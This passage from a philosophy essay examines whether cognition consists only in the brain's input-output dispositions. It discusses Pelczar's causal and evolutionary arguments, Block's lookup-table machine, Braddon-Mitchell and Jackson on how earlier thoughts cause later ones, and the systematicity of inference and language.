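A cause also doesn't have to be immediate to be real. Stephen Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, makes this point with an argument from Bertrand Russell. Suppose that *c* causes a later event *e* by way of an event *d* in between. Then *c* isn't strictly enough for *e*, because *e* wouldn't have followed without *d*. It isn't strictly required either, because once *d* has happened, *e* will follow whether or not *c* came first. If a real cause had to be both enough and required in this strict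 sense, nothing could cause anything later than itself. Yablo concludes that the standard is absurdly high. So a belief can cause behaviour from deep inside the brain and doesn't have to be placed at the surface.

Pelczar answers that C1 covers dispositions as well as behaviour. You believe that voles are mammals even when you are asleep. The belief isn't causing any behaviour then, but you remain disposed to say "yes" if someone wakes you and asks. On this reading, the belief is a standing disposition of the output surface to respond in certain ways to the input surface, not a burst of activity in the motor neurons. Nothing comes between that disposition and the body's disposition to answer.

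Pelczar also separates cognitive states from cognitive properties. An input-output functionalist can say that your belief is a state of your whole brain, much of it far upstream, as long as its input-output properties are what make it that belief. Both answers give dispositions a large role, and philosophers disagree about whether dispositions cause anything.

### Dispositions and their causal bases

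When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, one might say that its fragility caused it to break, or that its molecular structure did. Block reports that the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle rejected the first description. For Ryle, being brittle was simply the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), who were not behaviourists, reached a similar conclusion in *Three theses about dispositions*, where they held that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is not causally active.

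The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions sets out their reasoning. A disposition's causal basis is the property, or combination of properties, that together with the stimulus is sufficient for the response and actually produces it. If the disposition only makes a response probable, the basis is what is sufficient for that probability, so the definition also covers the conditional probabilities in Pelczar's theory.

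Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that dispositions have bases by imagining that an object is knocked in a deterministic world. Earlier conditions determine whether it breaks. If it doesn't, it isn't fragile. If it does, something was causally sufficient for the breaking, and the object's contribution to this is the basis of its fragility.

Next, they argue that the disposition is distinct from its basis. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Fragility can't be identical with both, since they are different. But given the knock, no property of the object besides the basis is needed to explain the breaking, so they conclude that "the disposition does nothing".

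Pelczar says that a brain has its input-output dispositions largely because of its interstitial properties, so its wiring is at least the main part of the causal basis of those dispositions. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right, the wiring and the input produce the output, and the disposition contributes nothing. C2 would then be false of dispositions, and anyone who still accepted C1 would have to look for our cognitive features in the wiring.

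Some input-output properties escape this argument because they aren't dispositions. The firing of a motor neuron, for example, makes a muscle contract. But it lasts only a fraction of a second, while a belief may last a lifetime. So the input-output properties that most clearly cause behaviour don't resemble beliefs, and it is doubtful whether those that do resemble beliefs cause anything.

Mainstream functionalists can't simply adopt this argument, because it also applies to functional organisation. An organisation that neurons and silicon chips could share is distinct from the neurons that realise it in your brain, just as fragility is distinct from weak molecular bonds. By the same reasoning, only the neurons have causal power, not the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument resembles those that Block and Jaegwon Kim have used against the causal power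 of mental properties in general. Realiser functionalists can accept the result, because they already identify a belief with whatever state fills its role in a given creature. But that doesn't tell them whether the role includes anything besides inputs and outputs.

Philosophers can also defend the causal power of dispositions in several ways, not all of which help Pelczar. Armstrong argued that a disposition is by definition whatever plays a certain causal role, and that since the basis plays the role, the disposition is the basis. On this view, dispositions cause whatever their bases cause. But if your brain's input-output disposition is its wiring, a machine with different wiring doesn't share that disposition, even if it responds exactly as you do. Armstrong's reply would therefore defend C2 but block the conclusion that Pelczar wants to draw about machines.

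Stephen Mumford's version is more useful to an input-output functionalist. He identifies each *instance* of a disposition with an instance of its basis, but doesn't treat the disposition and its basis as the same property. A brain and a machine could then share a disposition, and its instance in each would have effects. Elizabeth Prior complained that it isn't clear what a "property instance" is if one instance can belong to two different properties.

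Jonathan Schaffer objects to the assumption that an event can't have two sufficient causes at once. When a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it. Similarly, the wiring and the disposition may both cause the output. But the causal argument needs more than this, because C2 says that input-output features are *the* features primarily responsible for behaviour. If the wiring is equally responsible, we can't infer from this which of the two is the belief.

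### Causes in proportion to their effects

A better defence of C2 would explain why we should credit the disposition more than the wiring. Yablo's 1992 work on mental causation suggests one. In an example that *Proportionality* (2021) takes from it, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It is better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo goes further and claims that only the statement about red is true.

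The general idea is that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. Yablo makes this exact with the notion of screening off:

*x* screens off *y* from an effect *e* if, had *x* occurred without *y*, *e* would still have occurred.

A cause must then screen off anything of which it is a part, and no part of it may screen it off. Here, a part of something is what remains when one removes some of its detail, so driving home is part of speeding home, and being red is part of being scarlet.

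A brain's wiring sustains an input-output disposition. If the brain had had the same disposition but different wiring, the body would have behaved in the same way, so the disposition screens off the wiring, as red screens off scarlet. Pelczar doesn't cite Yablo, but uses almost exactly this comparison to defend the evolutionary argument. The comparison seems to be the best support for C2, because it gives the disposition priority over the wiring without denying that the wiring produces the output.

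Wiring may not be related to disposition as scarlet is to red. Both *Determination and mental causation* (1997) and *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argue that the comparison fails for physical and mental properties. One condition in *Crimson brain, red mind* is that specific versions of the same property must exclude one another, just as nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over. Causal bases don't seem to meet this condition, because a brain could contain two circuits, one a spare, each of which was enough for the same input-output disposition. If the disposition isn't part of the wiring in Yablo's sense, his principle doesn't disqualify the wiring as a cause. But the counterfactual still shows that the details of the wiring made no difference to what the body did.

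The principle may also go further than an input-output functionalist wants. Suppose someone asks you whether voles are mammals, and you say "yes". Your answer required only a disposition to say "yes" to that question. If your belief is an input-output property, it includes many other dispositions, such as the disposition to put a picture of a vole with the mice and not with the lizards. Your answer required none of these. Taken strictly, then, the principle credits the answer to a single disposition and not to the belief.

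Saying that you answered "yes" because you were disposed to answer "yes" barely explains your answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Molière's joke about the philosopher who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Pelczar could reply that a belief is supposed to explain a whole range of responses, and is proportionate to that range. The reply is reasonable, since C1 concerns our dispositions in general.

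In other cases the principle seems to pick out causes that involve things outside the brain. Yablo borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Countless brain states could have amounted to this desire, and they are united by their relation to the roof, since they form no natural anatomical group. If the desire is the cause proportionate to the jump, it will be hard to describe using only the intrinsic properties of the cat's brain, which are all that Pelczar's theory allows.

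The most serious difficulty is deciding which effects to consider. If the effect is bodily behaviour, input-output properties will always be the right cause, because everything deeper in the brain affects the body only through the output surface. But beliefs also explain other thoughts. Someone lying awake at night puts together two things they already believe, realises that a friend has lied to them, and never mentions it. A mainstream functionalist can say that the cause proportional to this realisation is a kind of organisation inside the brain, less specific than the neurons but more specific than input-output properties. Pelczar would answer that the realisation is itself an input-output property, since it changes what the person would do if certain things happened. That answer assumes input-output functionalism, so it can't be a reason to accept it.

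### The evolutionary argument

Pelczar's other argument asks what brains are for:

- E1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive.
- E2. Those primary evolved properties are the ones by which our brains give our bodies advantageous behavioural dispositions.
- E3. So our cognitive properties are the ones by which our brains give our bodies those dispositions.
- E4. The properties by which our brains do this are their input-output properties.
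- E5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties of our brains.

The argument for E2 is that genes that build a brain improve their chances of replication mainly by building one that makes the body behave in useful ways. It also helps if the brain is durable and uses little energy, but Pelczar considers these advantages secondary, because if they had been the main influences on evolution, life would never have got beyond microbes that survive in extreme conditions. Durability and low energy use are also useful in every organ, so they can't explain why brains differ from lungs. The explanation has to come from what each organ distinctively does.

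Someone might object to E2 that the brain stem controls breathing and heartbeat and the hypothalamus regulates temperature. Pelczar responds by restricting E1 and E2 to the properties that aren't involved in such automatic regulation.

For E4, Pelczar relies on the comparison that resembles Yablo's principle. A brain's wiring affects the body only through the brain's input-output properties, and different wiring with the same input-output properties would have given the body the same dispositions. The brain's global organisation also determines those dispositions, but only because it includes the input-output properties.

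Pelczar expects most resistance to E1. A mainstream functionalist can say that our cognitive properties are the interstitial properties that underlie the brain's primary evolved properties, or a mixture of both kinds. Cognition might have as much to do with *how* the brain carries out its main function as with the fact that it does so. Pelczar accepts that the argument doesn't rule this out, but again asks for a good reason to believe it.

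### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait lets us test this argument more closely. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) explains that there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population, whereas there is selection *of* a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason.

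Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes a child's toy that Sober used to illustrate the distinction. The toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by two layers of holes, with smaller holes in the lower layer. It contains small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls. When a child shakes it, the red balls end up at the bottom. The toy has selected red balls and small balls, but it has selected only for smallness, because a small ball of another colour would also have reached the bottom and a larger red one would not.

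Hearts are a biological example. They pump blood and make a thumping noise, and every animal with one of these traits has the other. Sober (2010) argues in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that there was nevertheless selection for pumping and not for thumping, because only the pumping caused animals to do better. Biologists could test this by muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping but keeping the noise in others.

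By Sober's definition, there was selection for a certain sort of brain wiring as well as for useful responses to the environment, because the wiring produced the responses that helped animals survive and reproduce. On Pelczar's account, selection was for the responses and the wiring came with them, which can make the wiring look rather like the colour of the balls in Sober's example. But a ball's colour does nothing to get it through a hole.

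The test for the balls can't fully separate the wiring from the responses. An animal with the same responses and different wiring would have done just as well, which suggests that selection wasn't for the wiring. But the test also requires an animal with the same wiring and different responses, and under the actual laws of nature, a brain with exactly that wiring, connected to its surfaces in the same way, would have the same input-output dispositions.

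Artiga explains that the test fails in such cases. Imagine another toy that sorts balls by the light they reflect and lets only red ones through. It selects for colour, as opposed to size, and also for redness. It makes no sense to ask which of these is the real target by imagining a red ball with no colour. Artiga argues that the same is true of any functional property and the state that realises it.

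So there could have been selection for both the wiring and the input-output properties. That removes one possible reason for treating the wiring as a by-product, but it doesn't make the wiring part of cognition. Similarly, there was selection for heart muscle as well as for pumping, but pumping doesn't require muscle, because a plastic pump can do it.

Sober's definition of an adaptation helps show where the two sides disagree. A trait T is an adaptation for doing X if T evolved because it was selected for, and it was selected for because having it caused X. For example, the heart is an adaptation for pumping blood. For the brain, X is presumably advantageous behaviour. Pelczar identifies cognition with the properties that directly guide this behaviour. A mainstream functionalist can say instead that cognition is T, an internal organisation that evolved because it made animals behave in advantageous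 ways. Both accounts are consistent with everything we know about how brains evolved.

Pelczar's evolutionary argument depends on what "thinking" means. Pelczar says brains evolved to think as lungs evolved to breathe. Lungs benefit an animal by getting oxygen into its blood. During some operations, a heart-lung machine does this while the patient's lungs are still, so the patient gets the benefit of breathing without breathing. "Breathing" names one way of getting oxygen, while "pumping" applies to anything that moves blood. The evolutionary argument works if "thinking" is like "pumping" but not if it is like "breathing", and natural selection would have produced the same brains in either case.

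The word "primary" doesn't settle this, because Sober's definition doesn't rank traits as primary or secondary. If having an economical brain helped an animal survive, then economy was also a target of selection. Pelczar has good reason to set economy aside, because it is useful in every organ. But that reason doesn't apply to internal features peculiar to brains, such as the way they learn or draw conclusions, which are the features mainstream functionalists usually have in mind.

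Selection couldn't have favoured one brain over another if both produced the same behaviour using the same resources. This may be why the evolutionary argument is appealing. But it shows only that any difference in thought between two such brains wouldn't have affected survival. An input-output functionalist also has to claim that there could be no such difference.

### Six conditions for a requirement

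In both arguments, therefore, Pelczar challenges mainstream functionalists to give good reasons to think that some interstitial property is necessary for cognition but not for the relevant input-output properties. Mainstream functionalists don't bear the whole burden of proof, because C1 and E1 already assume that there is no such property. But the challenge is fair, because anyone who says that a machine with a person's input-output properties lacks something should be able to say what it lacks.

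Intelligent animals have similar wiring, but as Pelczar observes, they also have similar input-output properties, so the similar wiring fits both views. Pelczar's and Block's objections to particular proposals suggest six conditions for a good reason, though neither sets out in full what would count as one.

1. *The property can vary while inputs and outputs stay fixed.* Learning won't do if it only means changing one's responses after experience, because the whole-body lookup machine does that too. To support mainstream functionalism as Pelczar defines it, the variation must also be naturally possible. A rule against storing every response in advance doesn't meet this standard, if Shieber is right that no such store could exist and keep up with a person.

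2. *Human thinkers have it.* This makes any proposed requirement a factual claim about human brains, which psychologists could discover to be false. Block considers what to say if people turned out to work by searching a list of strings, and isn't sure. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human beings, the lookup machine would then be intelligent. Block compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?", and points out that the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against the supposition. But more plausible requirements carry a greater risk. For example, Block objects to one proposal about efficient search on the grounds that human brains might not satisfy it.

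3. *It is functional, and not a matter of material.* Electrochemical signalling meets the first two conditions. It can vary while inputs and outputs stay the same, and human thinkers have it. But anyone who requires it for its own sake is an organicist. A functionalist needs a requirement that silicon could satisfy if someone organised it in the right way. For this reason, the argument that causal bases do all the work can't be the whole of a functionalist's case, since it leads past the organisation to the neurons.

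4. *It does not exclude plausible alien minds.* A requirement that excluded Block's Martians would be chauvinistic. One way to avoid this is to prohibit a certain kind of processing instead of requiring one, as psychologism does. The difficulty is to find a rule that lets in the Martians and keeps out the machine. The more kinds of processing it allows, the more likely it is that some system with a person's input-output properties and an unfamiliar interior will satisfy it.

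5. *There is a reason, beyond intuition about one example, why lacking it removes cognition.* Even if the lookup machine clearly doesn't think, the example doesn't tell us which of the machine's many differences from a person is responsible. Sober discusses a simple case of the same problem, in which someone who gets tipsy on whisky and ice wonders which of the two did it. One can find out by trying each without the other, but a single example in which everything differs at once gives no such help. Block also warns against adding a clause to a definition just to exclude a counterexample, because someone may think of another that the clause doesn't cover. A rule against search that grows exponentially might exclude the lookup machine, for instance, and still admit the device that calculates the paths of all the particles in a person's body, since it can go on solving the same equations indefinitely.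 A good reason would connect the missing feature with what beliefs or intelligence are, so that it also applied to machines that nobody has yet imagined.

6. *The verdict holds when one adds the same feature to a clear thinker.* If some feature of the lookup machine prevents it from thinking, the feature should also prevent a person from thinking. Pelczar applies this test by imagining that a demon wrote down all the possible responses of a person's brain before the person was born. The person would obviously still think, so the mere existence of such a record doesn't prevent thought. The test is easy to misuse, however, because the feature has to be the same in both cases. A notebook that nobody consults is very different from a list that controls what a body does. And if one changes the person enough to make the feature the same, it may no longer be clear that the person thinks. The test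 can also miss a combination of features that together prevent thought, although neither would do so alone.

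## Dependence on earlier thought, and whose thought it is

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson report an intuition that the lookup-table machine is mindless and explain what it lacks. They say that earlier thoughts don't cause later ones in the right way in the machine, as they do in a thinker. Jackson had written about the example before, in *Block's challenge* (1993), and Armstrong responded in the same volume with *Reply to Jackson's "Block's challenge"* (1993). Jackson also coined the name "Blockhead", according to Pautz and Stoljar in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*.

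Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain the machine's lack of intelligence by the kind of causes behind its responses, not by the fact that its programmers settled them all in advance. If determinism is true, earlier events settle everything that anyone does, and adding random fluctuations wouldn't make anybody more rational. You see a chair only if the chair causes your perception, and they think that belief and rationality also need the right causes. Believing that the Earth is flat isn't irrational in itself, but it is irrational for someone with our other beliefs and our past. Suppose that a brain scientist inserts a probe that causes you to have the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. When you announce the proof, it is either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, not yours.

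### The active node

Their explanation of what goes wrong in the machine starts with chess. You can play good chess without being good at chess if an expert tells you every move. A chart would work as well if experts drew it as a tree like Block's, with one good reply to each move White could make. A change in the rules could make the chart useless, but with enough patience the experts could add branches for every possible change.

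A chart for a whole life works in the same way. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call each set of entries a *node*. A node lists the inputs the machine might receive at that point and an output for each, like one sheet of the workbook described earlier. Only one node is *active* at a time. Suppose node α is active and the machine receives input 3. It produces the output listed for that input, and node γ becomes active. The machine will then respond to input 1 with output *b* and to input 3 with output *c*.

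γ is active because of the input α received, and a different input would have led the machine to search a different list. But that history doesn't explain why γ pairs input 1 with output *b*. The programmers wrote that entry beforehand, and it would be there even if γ had never become active. The paper compares this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe affects what the cook does next, but not the contents of the sauce recipe. In a person, by contrast, the content of a thought typically depends on the content of earlier thoughts.

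They add that even a sundial has a kind of dependence that the machine lacks. Whatever makes it tell the time on Monday is a major cause of its telling the time on Tuesday, so its maker has nothing more to do. This comparison is not entirely clear, because the lookup table also lasts from Monday to Tuesday without further work from its makers. The contrast appears only when one compares the sundial with single nodes, since the programmers had to write Tuesday's node as well as Monday's, whereas nobody has to make a second sundial.

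### Calculating and looking up

Any system that changes in response to inputs fits the same pair of equations, at least if one ignores chance:

next state = *f*(state, input)

output = *g*(state, input)

In the lookup-table machine, the state is the active node, *g* is the column of outputs, and *f* is the column of next nodes. In a brain, the state is the condition of all the internal wiring, including the strength of its connections, and *f* and *g* follow from how neurons work.

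Written like this, the two systems look very similar. In each, *f* and *g* stay the same, and history affects only which state the system is in. The laws of nature, not your past, determine how a given possible state of your brain would respond to a given input, whether or not your brain ever gets into that state. So the fact that history never alters the contents of a node doesn't yet distinguish the machine from a person.

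McDermott takes the similarity further. A computer running an accurate model of Aunt Bertha for an hour would almost certainly never be in the same state twice, so a diagram of everything that could happen to it would be a branching tree, like the diagram of the lookup table.

The remaining difference is in how a system gets from one state to the next. Two machines might each keep a running total from 0 to 999 and receive one digit at a time. One looks up each new total in a table, which needs an entry for every combination of a total and a digit, or 10,000 entries in all. The other calculates the new total using three wheels, one for each digit of the total, and the same mechanism does the adding whatever the total is.

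Both machines go from 347 to 352 when they receive a 5. In the calculating machine, the total still starts with a 3 because it started with a 3 before, and that wheel hasn't moved. In the other machine, the entry for 347 just lists 352, and the entries for 352 don't depend on the entries for 347.

A fault affects the two machines differently. If the calculating machine adds 7 and 5 to get 13, it will give a wrong answer whenever it adds 5 to any of the 100 totals that end in 7. If someone alters the other machine's entry for 347 and 5, it will give a wrong answer only when it adds 5 to 347.

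Aunt Bertha's table is like the second machine. Suppose the programmers change one reply in the table, so that it says she had eggs for breakfast instead of toast. Five minutes later the judge asks again, and the reply is toast, because the programmers wrote the later replies separately. If a surgeon could change a person's memory of breakfast, both of the person's answers would change.

This seems to be the best reason for taking the requirement seriously, because it concerns what beliefs are. We ordinarily think of a belief as a lasting state that affects many different responses. The person has a single state of this kind, while the table has only a vast number of replies that happen to agree. Pelczar could answer that a belief is just the pattern of dispositions, which the unaltered table has for as long as the person does. But the table lacks a kind of organisation that people presumably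 have and silicon could have, so a functionalist is entitled to ask whether that organisation matters.

It is hard to say how much of this organisation a thinker needs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that someone who can find a square root only by looking it up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. But most people remember seven times eight instead of calculating it, and the calculating machine might use a small table to add its digits. A system can look up some answers and calculate others, and no particular proportion of lookup stands out as the point where thinking stops.

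Even if the requirement is correct, it may be too weak for mainstream functionalists' purposes. It excludes a lookup table that could not exist at the necessary size. But an artificial neural network that calculates each new internal state from the previous one seems to meet the requirement, however little it resembles a brain in other ways. Mainstream functionalists who doubt that such a network thinks will need a different objection.

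### The demon's notebook

Pelczar makes two replies to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. One is that the machine's dispositions do depend on its past, because they depend on which sheet is open, which depends on earlier sheets and inputs. This reply alone doesn't answer them, because they already accept that the past determines which node is active but deny that this is enough.

Pelczar thinks the only other difference Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have found is that the machine contains an advance description of everything it could be disposed to do. The second reply, which is meant to show that this is harmless, starts with the demon's notebook from the previous section. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson themselves say that there is a true story about how each of us would respond to every possible series of inputs, so they can agree that the notebook makes no difference while it is unused, but the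 machine does use its table.

Pelczar imagines that the state of your brain at one moment cannot bring about its state at the next. Instead, at every moment, the demon takes account of your brain's earlier states and its present input, finds the right page in the notebook, and puts your brain into the state described there. Pelczar sees no appreciable difference between this brain and Blockhead's, but says that you would still have exactly the beliefs and desires you actually have. Many early modern philosophers thought that all causation over time works like this, with God in the demon's role. They may have been wrong, but their theory didn't imply that they had no beliefs.

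The case does make it plausible that a third party can bring about the steps in someone's thinking. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have their own reason to accept this, because of what they say about John Searle's Chinese room. In their version, a man in a Dallas laboratory called Tex, who knows no Chinese, follows an English book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. A radio connects the room to a robot in Kowloon, and the book amounts to a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. They conclude that someone, whom they call Lin, now understands Chinese, although Tex doesn't. Tex does all the calculations that make up Lin's mental states, so her thinking would stop if he stopped working.

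They also allow Tex's book to keep track of what has happened merely by having different pages open. So their complaint has to be about what is on the pages, since they can't object to the machine just because its only record of the past is which node is active, or to the demon just because the demon does the work.

Each page of the demon's working notebook describes a complete state of your brain, including its internal wiring, and your brain then enters that state. If you remember having toast for breakfast, whatever stores that memory is in your brain at every moment, because the demon keeps putting it back. The pages also follow the sequence of states an ordinary brain would have gone through by itself. With the demon's help, you therefore still have nearly everything a mainstream functionalist might require. The machine's sheets contain only inputs, outputs and the numbers of other sheets,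 so the fact that you still think doesn't show that the machine does.

The two cases would be more alike if the demon's notebook listed only your brain's responses. The demon would then set your motor neurons directly, and the rest of your brain would lie idle. Your brain would be much like Blockhead's, but it would no longer be obvious that you were thinking. Input-output functionalists would say that you were, and mainstream functionalists would deny it, as they did about the machine.

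Block describes a similar arrangement but reaches the opposite conclusion to Pelczar's. A robot's head contains a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual of your psychology. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person gets a description of the sound, works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot's voice box make it. It seems to Block that the robot simulates your thoughts without thinking them.

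Block warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, and justifies the verdict by saying that the causal relations among the robot's states don't mirror those among ours. The brain with the demon does better than the robot by this standard, because each of the brain's states leads to the next in the usual pattern, though only with the demon's help.

By the same standard, the proof caused by the Goldbach probe isn't yours, because the probe would have caused the same thought whatever you had been thinking about. The demon's choice of page, however, depends on what you were thinking a moment ago. If that is enough to make the next thought yours, then causing a thought "in the right way" requires only the right pattern of dependence, even if someone steps in to maintain it.

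### The programmers' intelligence

Block also argues that the machine does not think, because its cleverness belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply in that exact conversation.

But people design every machine, so this argument might seem to show that no machine could be intelligent. Block answers that designers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours would be our own even if we owed it mainly to our parents' efforts. McDermott makes a similar point about programs that play games better than their programmers do, and that may find a forced win the programmer could never have seen. Both answers seem right, because writing a reply is clearly different from building something that can come up with one.

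Block supports the argument with an apparently true story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other. When the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move in the other game, waits for the second grandmaster's reply, and plays that against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones, who read about the method in a comic book, needs no skill. Block uses the story to answer the objection that he changes the meaning of "intelligent" by considering what happens inside the machine. He replies that our ordinary concept already allows for performances that only echo someone else's intelligence.

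Jones isn't much like the machine, though, because every move Jones copies is one that a grandmaster has just thought of in response to the game. Jones is more like a two-way radio, which produces sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block contrasts the machine with a radio because no question ever reaches the machine's programmers. With only one opponent, Jones would no longer play brilliantly. An input-output functionalist can therefore say that Jones never had the capacity to play well, whereas the machine has the capacity to answer sensibly and would keep it if all its programmers died.

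In another, closer example from Block, a person of little intelligence but extraordinary memory learns a complete set of replies from a team of brilliant philosophers, and can then carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation. The capacity is now inside the person, but it is still natural to credit the team with the philosophy.

McDermott argues that storing answers in advance is no different in principle from transmitting them. In his first case, an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answers the judge directly. In the second, a vast number of actors each record a reply to one possible question. The judge hears whichever recording fits, and the actors start work on the next question. In later cases, the actors work two questions ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the judge begins. McDermott sees no plausible point in this series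 where the judge stops communicating with the actors. He concludes that a table made this way shouldn't even be eligible for the Turing test, because it only passes on other people's thoughts.

With each step along the series, however, the judge's words have less influence on what any actor thinks. The first actor thinks about what the judge has said. By the end, the thinking is over before the conversation begins, so the judge's words have no influence on it. This seems more important than whether one still calls the exchange communication.

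The table's author needn't be human. In a 1997 mailing-list discussion, Hal Finney's *PHIL/AI* suggested making the table by running every possible conversation through a conscious program and recording its replies. Finney concluded that the table is a "conduit" to the person or program that produced the answers, and that the mind is there. More (1997), in *Re: PHIL/AI*, quoted this with approval. Finney's conclusion may protect the Turing test, since a judge who talks to the table is still, in a way, in touch with a mind. It doesn't help input-output functionalists, who say that the machine itself has a mind.

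### A table with no author

A table could also come about by chance. Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it were the product of a cosmic accident.

McDermott describes some of the tables that chance might produce. One would answer mathematical conjectures with proofs or counterexamples. If a proof took more than an hour to print, the judge could get the next part by typing the conjecture again with the words "Hour 2". Another table would compose symphonies in the style of Mozart, and another might contain the latest news. All but a tiny fraction of the possible tables would print gibberish, and nobody could ever inspect enough of a table to confirm that it was one of the few that didn't.

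Suppose that a table of this kind printed a proof that nobody had ever thought of. No programmer would deserve the credit, so attributing the intelligence to the programmers wouldn't explain why the machine lacks it. Block's explanation is that the machine's information processing is of the most elementary sort. Its replies seem intelligent either because they echo the intelligent people who wrote the table or, if the table arose by chance, because of a huge coincidence.

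The echo argument therefore can't show by itself that the machine doesn't think. It explains how a machine could talk so well without thinking. The reason for denying that it thinks has to come from its simple processing, and so from the missing "richness" that Block couldn't define. Pautz and Stoljar report that Block is sympathetic to the view that intelligence consists in having a particular computational property, and that empirical research has to discover which one. Someone who accepts that view will expect the table to lack the property, but an input-output functionalist has been given no reason to accept it.

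In any case, the table's origin isn't an interstitial property, because it isn't a feature of the machine's wiring. Two lookup-table machines could be exactly alike in every part even if programmers wrote one and the other arose by accident. They would then have the same internal wiring and the same input-output properties. If only one of them could think, two systems with the same global functional organisation would differ in whether they had minds, and both mainstream functionalism and input-output functionalism would be false.

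The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a similar accident, in which random processes in a swamp produce Swampman, an exact duplicate of him. Davidson denied that Swampman would have thoughts. But anyone who holds that a system's internal organisation settles whether it thinks has to say that Swampman does think, so they can't say that the table fails to think because of where it came from.

If thinking required an actual history of earlier thoughts, Swampman would start out mindless and could hardly ever begin to think, because no earlier thought causes his first one. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson probably don't require such a history, since they say that if Frankenstein makes a person on Monday, nobody has to do anything extra to determine how that person will respond to things on Tuesday. They are better understood as requiring a system to be organised so that its present states would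 shape the content of its later ones. Swampman's brain is organised this way from the first moment, but the table isn't, whether programmers wrote it or it came about by chance.

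## Inference and systematic structure

Suppose you hear a rooster crowing, remember that the Sun is about to rise when it crows, and conclude that the Sun is about to rise. According to Pelczar, who gives this example, you have made an inference only if the last belief depends on the other two. You could have the same thoughts in the same order without that dependence, but you would not have inferred anything.

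The dependence doesn't have to follow the rules of logic. Someone might believe that if the rooster is crowing, the Sun is about to rise. If they also believe that the rooster isn't crowing, they might conclude that the Sun isn't about to rise. This is a bad argument, since the Sun can rise without the rooster crowing, but the person has still reasoned. Someone who held the same three beliefs for unrelated reasons would not have reasoned, either well or badly.

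Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson wanted later thoughts to depend on earlier thoughts in general. Inference more specifically requires one particular belief to depend on two others. That seems to require separate internal states that can affect one another. In the lookup-table machine, only which sheet is open changes, so inference is a promising place to look for something the machine lacks.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, show how firmly we assume that beliefs are separate. In their example, Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether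 Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. A belief he has long held may have played no part in the inference.

Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs and desires are separate states with contents, and one can be causally active while another is idle. The states needn't be fully independent, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. But once Henry has that background, he can wake from a nap having forgotten only where the keys are.

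### One cause behind many abilities

A thinker who has one ability also has related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can think that the cat chased the dog, and anyone who can reason from the rooster to the sunrise can reason in the same way from rain to a wet road. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature *systematicity*. In 1988 they used it to challenge connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. To explain systematicity, they proposed that people have a *language of thought*, in which thoughts consist of parts that recombine as words do in sentences. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionists lack an adequate theory of thought if they can't explain systematicity, and they have no alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by building one out of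 networks.

Systematicity alone can't distinguish a thinker from a lookup-table machine, because a machine that gives all of a person's answers has the same families of abilities. Mainstream functionalists therefore need a claim about how a thinker works inside, such as that related abilities have a common cause. In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans made a claim of this kind about understanding language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) presents Evans's example along with several objections.

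Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. One way to state their meanings is to give 100 separate rules, such as:

"*Fa*" is true if and only if John is bald.

Another way needs only 21 rules. Ten link each name to a person, for example *a* to John. Ten link each predicate to a property, for example *F* to being bald. The last rule is that a sentence is true if and only if the person named has the property that the predicate is linked to. Together, the 21 rules imply all 100 separate rules.

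A speaker could have either set of rules and now give the same answer about every sentence. The difference lies in how the speaker would gain and lose these abilities:

| | 100 separate rules | 21 shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Current answers about the 100 sentences | All correct | All correct |
| After learning ten sentences that contain each word once | Understands those ten | Can work out the other ninety |
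| After learning one new name | Needs ten more rules | Needs one more rule |
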